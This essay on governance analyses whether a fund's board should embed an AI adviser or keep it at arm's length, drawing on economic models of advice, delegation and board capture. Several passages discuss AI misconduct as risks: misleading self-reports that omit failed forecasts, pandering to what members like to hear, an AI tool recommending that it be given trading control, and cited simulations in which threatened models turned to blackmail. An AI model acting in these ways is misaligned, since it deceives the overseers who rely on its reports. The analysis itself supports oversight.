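Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, puts the loss of human ability into an equation:

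$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t).$$

$C_t$ is the ability of people in the institution to contest the AI's recommendations in year $t$. $D_t$ is the share of decisions they delegate, and $U_t$ is 1 if their ability goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets $\delta$ at 0.08 and $\alpha$ at 0.09. If the fund delegated half its decisions and its people kept practising on the rest, it would lose 4% of its ability a year, so losing half would take about 17 years. If it delegated everything and nobody practised, it would lose 17% a year, and more than half would be gone within four years.

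Sahoo's simulations reach a point of no return after about 18 years, or about 25 with registers for contesting AI decisions and rules that direct attention to high-impact problems. These dates deserve little weight because the equation has no term that lets ability grow. Decline is therefore inevitable in the model, and hiring and training new analysts can't help. The difference between practice and disuse is more informative, although it also depends on the chosen rates. One of Sahoo's four proposed remedies addresses disuse directly by reserving some important decisions for human deliberation, even when AI would be faster, so that people stay able to deliberate.

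### Trust where nobody can check

Sahoo also describes a "legitimacy paradox", in which a decision by an AI that optimises a known objective can look more legitimate than the same decision by an official using personal judgement. The AI looks most objective in fields too complex for people to verify, where they are least able to catch its mistakes.

Sahoo offers no evidence for this, and it could be wrong, since people sometimes distrust a system because they can't see how it works. Someone could test the claim on the fund. If it is right, members would defer more to the AI's thirty-year forecasts, which they can't check, than to its summary of last month's trades, which they can.

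Even if the paradox is real, keeping the AI outside wouldn't necessarily help. A written answer from an outside system may look more impartial than a comment from an AI that members have watched contradict itself in meetings. A separate human vote can also make the result look better examined than it was. Sahoo warns that formal channels for objections can similarly reassure people even when objections almost never succeed. Because the existence of a vote proves little, the board would need to look at how often it rejected the AI's advice and whether its reasons were good.

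### Competition

Branwen's main objection to tools is that users will keep replacing them with agents, partly because agents are faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, implies that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose the fund's staff take nine days to prepare a decision and the board takes one day to make it. AI that cuts the preparation to almost nothing makes the whole process nearly ten times as fast. Almost all the remaining delay then comes from the board, so its members look more like the problem as the AI improves.

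Accuracy can also come to favor leaving decisions to the machine. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program propose moves and picked among them. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

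Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what data to look at and how long to think will learn more efficiently. An agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This argument is less certain, because language models gained much of their ability by predicting fixed bodies of text, without acting on anything. Branwen replies that such models also learn to imitate the agents who wrote the text. Preventing this imitation is one purpose of the Scientist AI's labelling.

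*Tools want to become agents* extends the objection by pointing out that an AI asked for the best plan will consider every resource its owner has, including the AI itself. If the fund asked its tool for the cheapest way to rebalance the portfolio, the tool might correctly recommend that the fund let it do the trading. *Aren't AIs just tools?* also extends the objection, arguing that training for effectiveness makes systems more driven and that companies build agents because their customers want them. Branwen has been largely right on the commercial point, since the leading AI companies now build and sell agents.

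This objection does more damage to the case for distance where speed matters more. In high-frequency trading or defence against an automated cyberattack, an institution that waits for a human decision may lose, so the objection nearly defeats the case. The fund's board, however, decides how much risk to take over decades, and would gain very little by cutting its deliberation from a day to a minute. Deliberating puts it at some disadvantage to faster competitors, but not enough to give it a strong reason to stop.

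A related objection is that institutions that refuse AI will fall behind those that use it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that their own proposals face this problem. If some countries give up AI's economic benefits to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps" and to depend on international coordination. Bengio and colleagues also see global coordination as the only way out of such a race, and hope that safer AI will make agreement easier by offering many of the benefits without the worst risks.

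This means that one country or company, acting alone, can't protect people for long by abstaining. Keeping AI at arm's length is different from abstaining, because the institution still gets the analysis and gives up only the extra value of embedding the AI. If a good written question gets most of that value, rivals with embedded AI gain only a small advantage. Competition also threatens some institutions much more than others. A company can go bankrupt and an army can lose a war. A regulator has no competitor waiting to replace it, though the firms it regulates may become too fast for it to follow.

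### What an outside adviser misses

Distance also means that board members see fewer of the AI's faults and the AI gets less information about what the board wants. Attached papers and a staff analyst who questions the system daily would make up for part of this.

Questions that nobody thinks to ask are harder to deal with. An AI that answers only set questions can give a good answer about chip stocks while the fund's main risk is in its water company holdings. An observer with access to all the papers might have noticed that risk and, if allowed to speak up, could have warned people. Reading the answers more carefully won't help, because they don't mention the risk.

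Distance is still defensible despite this objection, but it costs more. The board needs enough capable people to notice what the AI can't see, which means paying for analysts whose work an embedded AI might have done more cheaply. The board could also give the AI the full papers once a quarter and ask what the board has overlooked. That would catch some of the problems, but for those few days the AI would have nearly all the access that the board had kept from it.

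## When should a decision body share power with an adviser that knows more?

A board with a better-informed adviser can ignore the adviser, ask for advice and then decide, or let the adviser decide. Economists have compared these options since the early 1980s, usually with managers, lobbyists or financial experts as the advisers. Their models show when asking for advice works and why letting the adviser decide sometimes works better.

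The investment board fits the standard example. It must choose what share of the fund to hold in stocks. The right share could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the adviser knows it. The fund can borrow, so a choice above 1 is possible but never right. The board's loss is the squared distance between its choice and the right share, so a miss of 0.2 produces four times the loss of a miss of 0.1. The adviser wants a share $b$ higher than the right one, where $b$ is the preference gap. If the right share is 0.4 and the gap is 0.1, the adviser wants 0.5.

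A board that ignores the adviser does best by choosing 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or 0.083.

### Why biased advice is vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that an adviser whose preferences differ from the board's will reveal only a range in which the answer lies. If the board believed exact numbers, the adviser would add 0.1 to the true figure. The board would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the adviser would add 0.2, and soon the numbers would be meaningless. The board can still believe a range, because exaggerating would then often move its choice further than the adviser wants.

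When the gap is 0.1, the adviser can credibly say only "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it. The board then chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the right answer is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. If the right answer is lower, the adviser prefers 0.15, and if it is higher, 0.65, so the adviser has no reason to lie.

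Each range has to be $4b$ wider than the one below it, which limits how many can fit between 0 and 1. That number, $N$, is the largest whole number for which $2N(N-1)b$ is below 1. The board's average loss from asking is then

$$\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}.$$

At a gap of 0.1, the adviser can distinguish two ranges ($N = 2$) and the loss is 0.031. At a gap of 0.01, it can distinguish seven and the loss falls to 0.003. Once the gap reaches 0.25, there is only one range, so the advice carries no information. These figures assume that the two sides settle on the most informative arrangement. They could instead get stuck in one where the adviser says nothing useful and the board rightly ignores the advice.

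A longer conversation can get slightly more information from the adviser. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that advice can improve when messages sometimes get garbled, and they describe a related result by Krishna and Morgan about talks with several rounds. In that model, the two sides first hold a meeting that may succeed or fail by chance, and the adviser says more afterwards only if it succeeds. An adviser who dislikes this gamble reveals more at the meeting itself. The benefit comes from deliberate uncertainty about whether the talks will continue, and has little to do with any familiarity or context an AI might gain inside an institution. It is also small, since at a gap of 0.1 no arrangement of this kind can bring the loss below 0.030.

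### Handing over the decision

If the board lets the adviser decide, the adviser picks the right answer plus $b$ every time, and the board loses $b^2$. With a gap of $b = 0.1$, the loss is 0.010, about a third of the loss from asking for advice instead. The board accepts a small, constant bias in exchange for full use of what the adviser knows.

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that a principal should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's own uncertainty. In the fund's example, the second term of the formula for asking is by itself at least $b^2$, the loss from handing over, whenever $N$ is 2 or more. Handing over is therefore better than asking whenever advice conveys anything, and it remains better until the gap reaches about 0.29. At a gap of 0.3, the loss from handing over is 0.090 and advice is worthless,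 so the nine members should decide by themselves.

A board can also hand over a decision without meaning to. *The Economics of Advice* (2011) models financial advisers whose clients may or may not be sophisticated enough to allow for bias. If the nine members take every recommendation at face value, the adviser recommends the right answer plus its bias $b$, and the board adopts it. The board's loss is then the same as if it had delegated the decision, even though its members still voted.

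Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An adviser who needs approval has to consider what will be approved as well as what is best. The result seems to count against the common arrangement in which an AI proposes and a person approves, but only where the AI plans around the veto and the conflict is not extreme. Extreme conflicts are what people fear most from AI.

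Real organisations also find it hard to promise not to interfere. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy point out in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so delegation lasts only while the boss has reason to keep her word.

*Accept or Reject* finds that useful advice and delegation lead to the same outcome when the board can only accept or reject a proposal and knows nothing itself. The adviser recommends some bad projects along with enough good ones to make acceptance worthwhile, and a more biased adviser gets more bad projects through. A board therefore gains much less from delegating to an AI when the question is whether to buy a company than when it is how much to buy.

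The board could also share control. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) studies a principal who can give an agent control of one of two related activities. If the activities are complementary, so that more of one makes the other more worthwhile, sharing control can improve what the agent reveals about the activity the principal keeps, by enough to justify the loss of control. If one activity can replace the other, sharing control makes communication worse. The fund might keep the decision about how large a stake to hold in a company and let the AI decide how much effort to spend influencing its management, since influence is worth more to a large shareholder. The fund shouldn't share control of two index funds that compete for the same money.

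### When the board doesn't know the gap

All of this assumes that the board knows how far the adviser's wishes differ from its own. Suppose instead that the gap is 0.1 nine times in ten and 0.9 otherwise. An adviser with the larger gap would borrow heavily to buy stocks. Handing over now costs

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.090$$

on average, which is worse than ignoring the adviser. The rare case causes nine-tenths of the loss.

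The board's loss from asking is only about 0.040. An adviser with the large gap always says "high", but the board allows for this and chooses about 0.62, so it never ends up with a share close to 1.9. Handing over the decision is better than asking only if the chance of the large gap is below about 3%. The board can also put more trust in advice that goes against the bias it suspects, since an adviser who wanted more stocks would have no reason to recommend very few. Blume and colleagues cite Morgan and Stocken's work on advisers of unknown bias, in which an adviser who shares the principal's aims can convey sufficiently low answers exactly.

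Letting the adviser choose freely up to a ceiling is better for the board than any of these options. With only a ban on borrowing, the average loss from handing over falls to 0.041. With a ceiling of 0.75, it falls to 0.025.

| Preference gap | Ignore the adviser | Ask, then decide | Hand over | Hand over up to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.055 |
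| Unknown (0.1 or 0.9) | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.025 |

The ceiling does very little harm when the adviser is nearly right and helps a great deal otherwise. It requires the board to know which way the adviser leans, since an adviser who might want too few stocks would need a floor as well. The board also has to enforce the limit, which is easier with a trading system that rejects oversized orders than with a rule in a policy document.

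These figures also help judge the argument that an embedded AI is easier to correct. In the model, successful correction means a smaller gap. If monthly corrections halve a known gap of 0.1, the loss from asking falls from 0.031 to 0.016. But if they halve the ordinary gap and leave the one-in-ten chance of a 0.9 gap unchanged, the loss from handing over without a ceiling is still 0.083, no better than ignoring the AI. Correcting everyday faults makes an AI safe to rely on only if it also makes rare, large faults less likely.

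A board that could tell which decisions carry the large gap would do better still. If the gap were 0.9 on one decision in ten and the board could identify that decision, it could delegate the other nine and choose blindly on the tenth, for an average loss of 0.017. The gap might be small for daily trading, for example, and large for the fund's overall risk target.

### Who really decides

A board can keep the right to decide and still have little effect on what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a principal and a subordinate who both investigate a set of possible projects. The principal has probability $E$ of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability $e$. If the principal learns this, she picks her own favourite. If she doesn't, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could be much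 worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the principal keeps formal authority.

If the nine members understand 20% of decisions well enough to choose for themselves, and the AI has a proposal 90% of the time, the AI effectively makes 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the decisions, even if it has no vote and doesn't attend the meeting.

The board also has less reason to investigate as the AI improves. Suppose the best project is worth $B$ to the board, the AI's preferred project is worth $\alpha B$ on average, and the AI finds that project with probability $e$. The board then gains $(1-\alpha e)B$ from becoming informed. If $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $e$ rises from 0.5 to 1, that gain falls from $0.55B$ to $0.10B$. Members who stop reading the papers may be responding sensibly to a better adviser, and telling them to be more diligent won't change their incentive.

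Having nine members can make rubber-stamping worse. When several members share the benefits of checking, each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Aghion and Tirole find that this usually reduces total oversight, except when each extra bit of checking is so much harder than the last that many small efforts achieve more than one large one. Urgency also leads to rubber-stamping. They give the example of company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives and by then usually have to approve it.

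How often the board overrules the AI is one measure of real authority, but Aghion and Tirole warn that it needs correcting because a subordinate who expects a rejection may never make the proposal. A low number of rejections could mean that the board is passive, or that the AI has learned what the board will accept.

In this model, delegation does make people work harder, because nobody is likely to overrule them. A manager whose boss can investigate everything has little reason to develop ideas of his own. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a boss gains from having somewhat more subordinates than she can properly supervise, because being overloaded makes her promise to leave them alone believable. Economists have used similar reasoning to explain why a board might want to be friendly with its chief executive.

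This benefit largely disappears with an AI, which doesn't search less thoroughly because the board rejected its last proposal. If neither side's effort depends on who has the final say, the model's own equations imply that keeping formal authority is better for the board by

$$E \, e \, (1-\alpha) B.$$

This value is never negative, so the board should keep the right to decide. But how much the right is worth depends on how much the board itself understands. With $e$ and $\alpha$ both at 0.9, it is worth $0.072B$ to a board that understands four decisions in five, and $0.018B$ to one that understands one in five.

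The effect on motivation still applies to the fund's human analysts. If the board adopts the AI's proposals regardless of what the analysts find, the analysts have less reason to investigate, and the board learns less from them. An institution could lose its independent knowledge this way even if it keeps all its staff.

A better-informed adviser may also share less. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate helps the boss investigate only when he expects to gain more from her informed choice than from getting his own way. The more likely he is to find a good project himself, the less he gains by helping her. *Advice and Competence* (2025) also finds tensions between an adviser's competence and the quality of the advice a leader can expect. A more capable AI won't necessarily be more informative unless developers can make it share what it knows even when doing so reduces its influence.

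### Knowing too much to carry out a threat

*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) showed that a board can be worse off for knowing more about how its agents work, because a principal who learns why an agent failed may no longer be willing to carry out a threat.

Suppose the fund tells an outside manager that it will replace her if she misses her target. Keeping her job is worth 20 to her, and avoiding hard work is worth 5. Working hard raises her chance of hitting the target from 50% to 90%. If every miss means dismissal, the higher chance of keeping her job is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 to her, which is more than 5, so she works hard. A board that sees only her results will carry out the threat, since a miss suggests that she isn't very good.

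Then the board gets full access to her office. After a miss, it can see that she is able and that a surprise interest-rate rise was the cause. Replacing an able manager would only hurt the fund, so the board keeps her. If she expects the board to excuse three misses in four, working hard gains her only 2, so she stops doing it.

Crémer later found, in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (2009), that cutting the flow of information can also give an agent a stronger incentive to reveal what it knows. In *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation* (1995), Dewatripont and Maskin identified circumstances in which an owner and a manager both want to limit what the owner can monitor.

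Crémer uses "arm's length" for a relationship in which the principal knows little about the agent, but keeping an AI at arm's length mainly limits what the AI knows and how it takes part. The two often go together, because people who work with a system every month see its failures and also hear the explanations for them.

Crémer's argument applies best to the AI's supplier, which wants to keep its contract. If the supplier's engineers give the board a reasonable explanation for each bad forecast, the board may never switch suppliers. The board could protect itself by setting a standard in advance and having people who haven't heard the explanations judge whether the supplier met it.

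Threatening to replace the AI itself could do harm, although the same threat makes Crémer's manager work better. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) note that the threat could set off misconduct in simulations like those in which models turned to blackmail.

It still makes sense to watch for plain misconduct. Aghion and Tirole note that when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement, closer monitoring always improves behaviour in the standard models. So the fund can safely log every trade and check for forbidden ones.

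### What changes when the adviser is an AI

The models assume an adviser who knows more than the board, and forecasting contests offer some evidence of how far that is true of AI. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from a lead of 20 points per question in spring 2025.

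An AI therefore probably forecasts better than nine board members who don't do it for a living, but about as well as the best people the fund could hire. If an AI and a human expert are equally accurate, the better choice in the models is whichever has the smaller and better-known preference gap, and the AI's remaining advantages are speed and price. The contests also leave out much of what the board decides. They use questions whose answers anyone can check within months, but no later event settles how much risk savers ought to bear.

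The models also assume that the adviser plans around the board's response, and an AI may not. Suppose an AI always recommends 0.1 too much because of how its developers trained it. The board can subtract 0.1, as it would with a thermometer that reads high, and its loss falls to zero. The board then does better by asking for advice than by handing over the decision. This reverses Dessein's result, which depends on an adviser who anticipates the correction. To test whether a given AI behaves like the thermometer or like Crawford and Sobel's adviser, the board could announce a correction and see whether the recommendations change.

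An AI could become more like a strategic adviser if its supplier trains it on whether clients accept its proposals. *Pandering to Persuade*, by Che, Dessein and Kartik, analyses an adviser who wants the decision-maker to choose some project over doing nothing. Such an adviser may recommend the project that is easiest to accept even when another would be better. Embedding the AI could increase this risk, because it would learn from three years of minutes what the board's nine members like to hear as well as what they need. The board could reduce the risk by sharing the facts and its reasons for past decisions, but withholding members' current leanings until the AI has answered.

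Findings about incentives apply least well to AI. Bester and Krähmer (2007), in *Delegation and Incentives*, found that delegation is never optimal if the agent must also work to carry out the chosen project and the law limits how much the agent can lose. Their model relies on pay to motivate effort, and an AI works without pay, so the result doesn't rule out delegating to an AI, even though an AI can't lose money. The result is more relevant to contracts with a supplier whose liability is capped at a year's fees.

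The preference gap also differs between human managers and AIs. A manager's gap usually comes from his career or his bonus, and he knows about it. An AI's gap may come from an incomplete instruction. *Governing AI Agents* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform without saying which methods are acceptable. The user could close some of that gap with more detailed instructions, whereas instructions can't stop a manager from wanting a promotion. But an AI's gap can be hard to see. Rauba and colleagues point out that people can read a model's parameters without being able to work out what they compute.

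The board has to estimate the gap from experience. If a large gap appears at random in one decision in ten, a board that makes one decision a month has a 28% chance of going a year without seeing one. When the supplier installs a new model, the board has to start its estimate again.

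## What happens when a board depends on the people it oversees?

Company directors also have to judge someone who knows more than they do. Many have full-time jobs elsewhere, so they rely on the chief executive to tell them how the company is doing and what it could do next. Economists have studied the effects of this reliance using data on thousands of American companies.

In the comparison with AI, the chief executive corresponds to the embedded AI, and the directors to the fund's nine members. In both cases, the supervised party gives its supervisors information and can influence how they work.

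### How managers capture a board

An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the interests, or share the outlook, of those it oversees. Directors who lack information are easier to capture, because they can't object to what they haven't heard about. *Institutional Failures, AI and Corporate Governance*, an article by Steve Kourabas and Cheng-Yun Tsang for the corporate governance institute ECGI, cites a description of even well-meaning directors as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated".

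Managers also influence who joins the board. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) notes that an American chief executive at least approves the list of candidates, and that shareholders almost always elect everyone on it. The paper cites research suggesting that chief executives prefer candidates who share their views or move in the same social circles.

A director may also go easy on a chief executive even without liking him. *Sacking a CEO can 'harm a board director's career'* (Hinks, 2025) reports research finding that directors who force out an underperforming chief executive lose some of their reputation. Overruling him even once is awkward, because a formal vote against him may weaken his authority over his staff.

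### Why some friendliness can pay

Adams and Ferreira (2007) showed in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* that the obvious remedy, a board of outsiders who owe the chief executive nothing, can backfire because the chief executive may tell such a board less.

In the model, the chief executive knows which group of projects is worth examining. The directors sometimes find this out themselves, but otherwise depend on him to tell them. If they know which group to examine, they can work out which project is best. They then try to take over the decision, and the more independent they are, the harder they try. If they fail, they advise him and he chooses.

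Telling the board therefore gets him better advice, but it also makes the board more likely to overrule him, because informed directors have more to gain by taking over. Let $L_0$ be his loss from choosing without useful advice, $L_1$ his loss with it, $I$ the board's independence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $v$ the value he puts on staying in control. He tells the board what he knows if

$$L_0 - L_1 \ge I L_1 (v - L_1).$$

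The left side is his gain from better advice. On the right, $I L_1$ is the extra chance of losing control, and the bracket is how much worse off losing it leaves him, after allowing for the better choice an informed board would make.

With the earlier preference gap of 0.1, $L_0$ is 0.083 and $L_1$ is 0.031. Suppose he values control at 4. He then withholds his information from a fully independent board but shares it with one whose independence is 0.43 or less. The owners lose 0.040 on average with that friendlier board and 0.093 with the uninformed, fully independent one. The uninformed board also interferes less, taking control of 1% of decisions compared with the friendly board's 1.8%, because it rarely knows of a better option.

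In this example, the owners seem to lose little by having a friendly board, because boards seldom take over. Even a fully independent and fully informed board would do so only 4% of the time. The chief executive also withholds information only if he values control a great deal. If he valued it at less than about 1.7, he would share information with any board, so the owners could have a fully independent one without losing what he knows. If he values control so highly that he would share information only with a very passive board, the owners may do better with a strict board that learns what it can by itself.

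Adams and Ferreira also consider splitting the two jobs, as some European countries do with separate management and supervisory boards. In their version, one board advises the chief executive and passes nothing on, so he tells it everything. The other only monitors him and can be fully independent. The drawback is that the monitors know less than a single board would.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

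Coles and colleagues tested for capture by calculating the share of each company's directors who had joined since the chief executive took office. They called these directors co-opted. Among companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American firms, the average co-opted share from 1996 to 2010 was 47%. Yet 69% of directors counted as independent by the usual test, which looks for jobs or other affiliations with the company. As chief executives stayed longer, the independent share hardly changed, while the co-opted share kept rising.

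Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the company's shares have done badly. Coles and colleagues found that this link was nearly two-thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation higher, which is about three more seats on a board of ten. On fully co-opted boards, the link almost disappeared. Having a fully co-opted board rather than no co-opted directors was also associated with about 22% more pay for the chief executive, but the chief executive's wealth was no more sensitive to the share price.

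Directors' formal independence did not explain chief executives' dismissals or pay very well. Independent directors who had joined under the current chief executive were associated with weak oversight, while those already on the board when the chief executive took over were associated with lower chief executive pay and with dismissals more closely tied to company results.

The study's measure of dismissal is crude because it counts any departure before the age of 60 as forced. A more serious objection is that a talented chief executive may stay longer, earn more and see more directors appointed without having captured any of them. Comparing each company with itself over time and adjusting for the chief executive's tenure partly addresses this objection.

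A change in the rules allowed a better test. After the accounting scandals that led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the American stock exchanges tried to make boards more independent by requiring listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short appointed new directors, which made their boards more co-opted because the new directors had joined after the chief executive. In this test, the result for pay held up well. The result for dismissals was in the same direction but had weaker statistical support, and an earlier finding that co-opted boards allow more investment was no longer distinguishable from chance.

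Later studies mostly agree that co-opted boards are more lenient. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* found that these boards were less likely to adopt rules for taking back executives' pay, especially when a co-opted director sat on the pay committee. *Co-Opted Directors and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) linked co-option to weaker environmental and diversity programmes. The link was stronger in industries where insiders know much more than outsiders.

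Leniency can also be useful. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* (Nguyen, Vu and Yin, 2021) found more innovation at companies with co-opted boards, and suggests that managers take more risks when one failure won't cost them their jobs. But a board that tolerates failure would also protect a poor manager.

### When outsiders know too little

Independence seems to help only when directors can find out what is going on. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) examines companies that had to add outside directors under the same reforms. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened where they couldn't.

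In a 2007 draft, whose figures may differ from the published ones, Duchin and colleagues treated information about a company as easy to get if many stock analysts followed it, forecast its earnings accurately and agreed with one another. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of outside directors was associated with a return on assets 1.6 percentage points higher where information was easy to get and 2.2 points lower where it was hard to get. Across all companies the two effects roughly cancelled out, which may be why earlier studies found so little effect.

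In *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Donald Bowen disputes the idea that managers had captured these boards. Some companies had to replace directors to meet the new rules. Others kept the same directors, who counted as independent under the new definition, and these companies did significantly better. Bowen concludes that insiders' knowledge is valuable and that the old boards generally suited their companies.

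I think this is stronger evidence against forced replacement than against concerns about capture. A company that replaced an insider with an outsider got a director who knew less about the business and had also joined under the current chief executive. The comparison therefore included no group of directors who were both well informed and free of the chief executive's influence.

Directors' trades in their own company's shares give some evidence of what they know. *Death by Committee?* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2016) studied more than 30,000 company-years and found that boards moved much of their work into committees made up only of independent directors. Committee meetings rose from about 11 a year to about 20. Where these committees did more of the work, the market responded less favourably when outside directors bought their own company's shares, and those purchases earned less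 over the next six months. Insiders' purchases did better. This suggests that the outside directors no longer knew as much of what the insiders knew. The paper also reports that companies' market value relative to their assets fell by 4.1% after governance reforms, but too much else changed in those years to attribute the whole fall to the committees.

Boards can sometimes make information easier to get. *When Do Independent Directors Improve Firms' Information Environments?* (Armstrong, Core and Guay, 2012) looked at 1,892 companies and found that those required to add independent directors generally became more transparent to investors. Their managers published more frequent and more precise earnings forecasts. But where managers were well protected from dismissal, forecasts became less frequent and less precise. That fits the friendly-boards model, in which a chief executive who fears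 interference shares less information.

Many companies kept a friendly board while complying with the new rules. *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (Wintoki and Xi, 2019) found that companies that had lacked an independent majority doubled their share of outside directors with social or professional ties to the chief executive. Small, young companies covered by few analysts did this most, and it did not reduce their performance. Wintoki and Xi contrast this with earlier work by Fracassi and Tate, who found that such directors reduce performance on average.

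Nearly all of these studies rely on the same American reforms, so together they provide less evidence than the same number of independent studies would. They usually compare companies that had to change their boards with companies that already complied. But Adams and colleagues found that committee work grew almost as much at the companies that already complied, so the comparison group changed too. I would rely most on the finding that a director's formal independence is a poor predictor of how strictly he or she will oversee anyone. How friendly the best board would be is much less certain, and probably differs between a supermarket chain and a young drug company.

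### What carries over to an AI

Control of information carries over most directly to AI. The AI's summaries would shape what the nine members know about both the fund and the AI, since a summary of last quarter's trades would be the AI's report on its own work. The AI could mislead them even without a motive. If its training favoured short, confident summaries, it might leave out its failed forecasts because they take a long time to explain.

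Influence over agendas carries over too. An AI that plans meetings, as one reportedly does at Lloyds, affects whether anyone discusses the AI's performance.

The concern about appointments applies to an AI only if the board uses it to make them, for example to shortlist new members or the analysts who check the AI's work. If the shortlists favoured people who are comfortable working from AI summaries, the board would slowly fill with members who seldom question one, even if none of them felt any loyalty to the AI. The fund could adapt the measure in *Co-opted Boards* by tracking the share of members who joined after the fund began using the AI and so have never done the job without it.

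The influence of pay and careers on company boards may not apply here, because the AI draws no salary and can't help a member get another directorship. Outvoting it doesn't weaken it in front of its staff, so the nine could reject its advice far more casually than directors reject a chief executive's. They might still grow fond of it, or feel embarrassed about dropping a system they had argued for, but the studies of company boards can't show how strong those feelings would be.

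The supplier is more like the chief executive. Its staff can befriend board members, it can offer them jobs, and it has a contract to protect. It also knows things about its model that the board doesn't, and it may disclose less about the model's faults to a client that seems ready to cancel.

The argument for a friendly board mostly does not apply to an AI. In the model, a chief executive withholds information because he wants to stay in control. If an AI does not value control, $v$ is zero, the right side of the condition is never positive, and the AI shares everything with even the strictest board. The nine would then gain nothing by being lenient with it. The trade-off would return if training had given the AI something like a wish to avoid rejection. The board could test for this, as it could not with a chief executive, by giving the AI the same papers twice, once with a note that members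 are inclined to reject its proposal, and comparing what it discloses.

The friendly-boards model doesn't show that embedding an AI improves its advice, although it seems to support people who argue for embedding on the grounds that closeness makes for better advice. The benefit in the model comes from getting a reluctant insider to talk, whereas embedding mainly gives the AI more of the board's own information. That information may still improve the AI's advice, for the reasons given earlier.

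### AI as a check on management

AI could also make a board less dependent on the people it oversees. Kourabas and Tsang point out that boards struggle to monitor managers because they lack time and information, and that AI could ease both shortages. A director could use AI to compare this year's risk report with the last ten, or to search every contract for a clause the managers' summary left out.

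The evidence from company boards gives this some support. If outside directors help where information is easy to get, making it easier to get should make them more useful. In the friendly-boards model, a board that can find things out for itself has less need of the chief executive's goodwill and can be stricter. But with the figures used above, the directors would need to learn the facts independently on more than 98% of decisions before they could do without his cooperation. If the preference gap were 0.2, about 70% would be enough.

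How much an AI can help depends on why the information is hard to get. Sometimes the only problem is that there is too much to read, and AI largely solves that. But when analysts disagree about a young drug company, they have usually read everything available without finding the facts they need. What insiders know about the quality of a research team may never have been written down. An AI can't summarise that, so it would probably help least in the companies where outside directors do worst.

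The AI's usefulness to the board also depends on who writes the records it reads. Suppose the fund's staff report that its office buildings have kept their value. An AI that reads only the staff's papers will repeat this, perhaps more persuasively than the staff did, but one that can see rent payments and the prices of similar buildings nearby could contradict it. So the board would need records the staff don't write, and someone other than the staff to choose and set up the system. Managers may also respond to the AI by putting less in writing, much as the well-protected managers in Armstrong and colleagues' study became vaguer in their forecasts.

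The check also weakens if both sides use the same AI. If the staff draft their papers with the system that the nine use to examine them, a mistake in the model can appear in both the papers and the examination, and the agreement will look like confirmation. The fund could avoid this by examining the papers with a different supplier's model, just as the two-board system keeps monitors apart from advisers.

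An AI can do this from arm's length by reading the rent records and sending the nine board members a list of discrepancies before each meeting. Embedding it in the meetings would let it hear the managers' explanations and challenge them on the spot, which could be valuable when an explanation doesn't match the records. But it would then also shape the discussion, and the board would have a second party to oversee whose account of events is hard to check. To find out how much independent records add, the board could test the AI on a few old decisions that turned out badly. It would give the AI only the staff's papers in one run and the underlying records in another, and see whether the second run raises problems that the first missed.

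## Do inspectors posted inside a firm see more or lose their independence?

Some regulators post their own staff inside the firms they regulate, to learn more than a company director can in a few days a year. An inspector who walks through a nuclear plant every day may spot a leak that nobody has recorded. But after years of working alongside the people who should have fixed it, the inspector may start to think about the leak as they do.

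### How regulators lose their independence

Regulatory capture occurs when a public agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The idea goes back to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

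Engstrom (2013) summarises the classic account, in which the cause is unequal stakes. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $100 million each and save 100 million people $10 each. The rule would save twice as much as it costs, but each company has a strong reason to fight it and hardly anyone else has a reason to defend it.

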